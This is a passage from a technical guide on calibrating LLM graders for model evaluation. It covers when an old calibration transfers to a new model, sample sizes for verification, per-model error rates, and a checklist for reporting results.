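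An evaluator can test an old calibration on a new model by verifying some of the new model's answers. If the fraction correct is far from the corrected estimate, the calibration does not apply. Twenty answers would have been enough to show that the figure of 24.4% for Gemma 3 was wrong. Small errors are much harder to detect. For a model with 70% accuracy, an evaluator needs about 660 verified answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point error, and with that many answers the old calibration is no longer needed.

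The evaluator should re-estimate the grader's error rates for the new pair, because comparing a single summary such as J is not enough. On engineering questions, Mistral Large's J did not differ clearly between Gemma 3 and Qwen, but its specificity was 64% for one and 80% for the other. Using one calibration for both models gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. For comparisons, the evaluator should estimate a separately for the cases where each model is right. With a = 0.85 and t = 0.60, limiting the error from b to two points of accuracy takes about 7,000 non-discriminative pairs. Collecting that many is realistic only for questions with short final answers, where pairs with matching answers need no verification.

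The evaluator should compare the question types with those in the original calibration. If the mix has changed, they should reweight the error rates to match, and verify answers to any new types of question.

If a check fails, the correction should not be applied. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses a calibration only for models that pass a test of whether it still applies. On programming tasks, calibration reduced the typical error by 32–84% for models that passed. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, however. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in J between Gemma 3 and Qwen, but the shared calibration put Gemma significantly behind with both graders even though the two models were practically tied.

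A safer approach is to use an old calibration to choose the grader and the value of λ, and then verify a fresh random sample of answers. The fresh sample keeps the estimate unbiased, however the grader judges the new model's answers.

### What to report

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting results from model graders. Extended to comparisons, it asks for:

- whether the figure is a raw score, a corrected score or an estimate with fresh verified answers, and the formula used;
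- how many answers people verified, which models and questions they came from, and how the evaluator chose them;
- the grader, its prompt and the opposing models;
- the grader's error rates for each model, with intervals: q₁, q₀ and J for single grades, or a, b and t for comparisons;
- which sources of error the confidence interval includes, such as the choice of questions, the size of the calibration set and variation between runs;
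- what the estimate assumes has stayed constant, and how much it would change if that were wrong.

Differences in a grader's error rates from one model to another can matter a great deal. Vossler and colleagues ranked models on olympiad mathematics problems. When they assumed that each grader had the same error rates for every model, their 95% intervals contained the true rank only 56% of the time. Allowing for large departures from that assumption raised the figure to 90%.

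Readers can judge an estimate when the report states the data behind it, as in "61% ± 6 points, based on 200 randomly chosen answers from this model, checked for correctness, and comparisons on 5,000 more questions." If the estimate relies on an old calibration, the report could state its assumptions, as in "A leads by 10 points if the grader favors neither model, and by 5 to 15 points if the grader picks A in 47% to 53% of ties."
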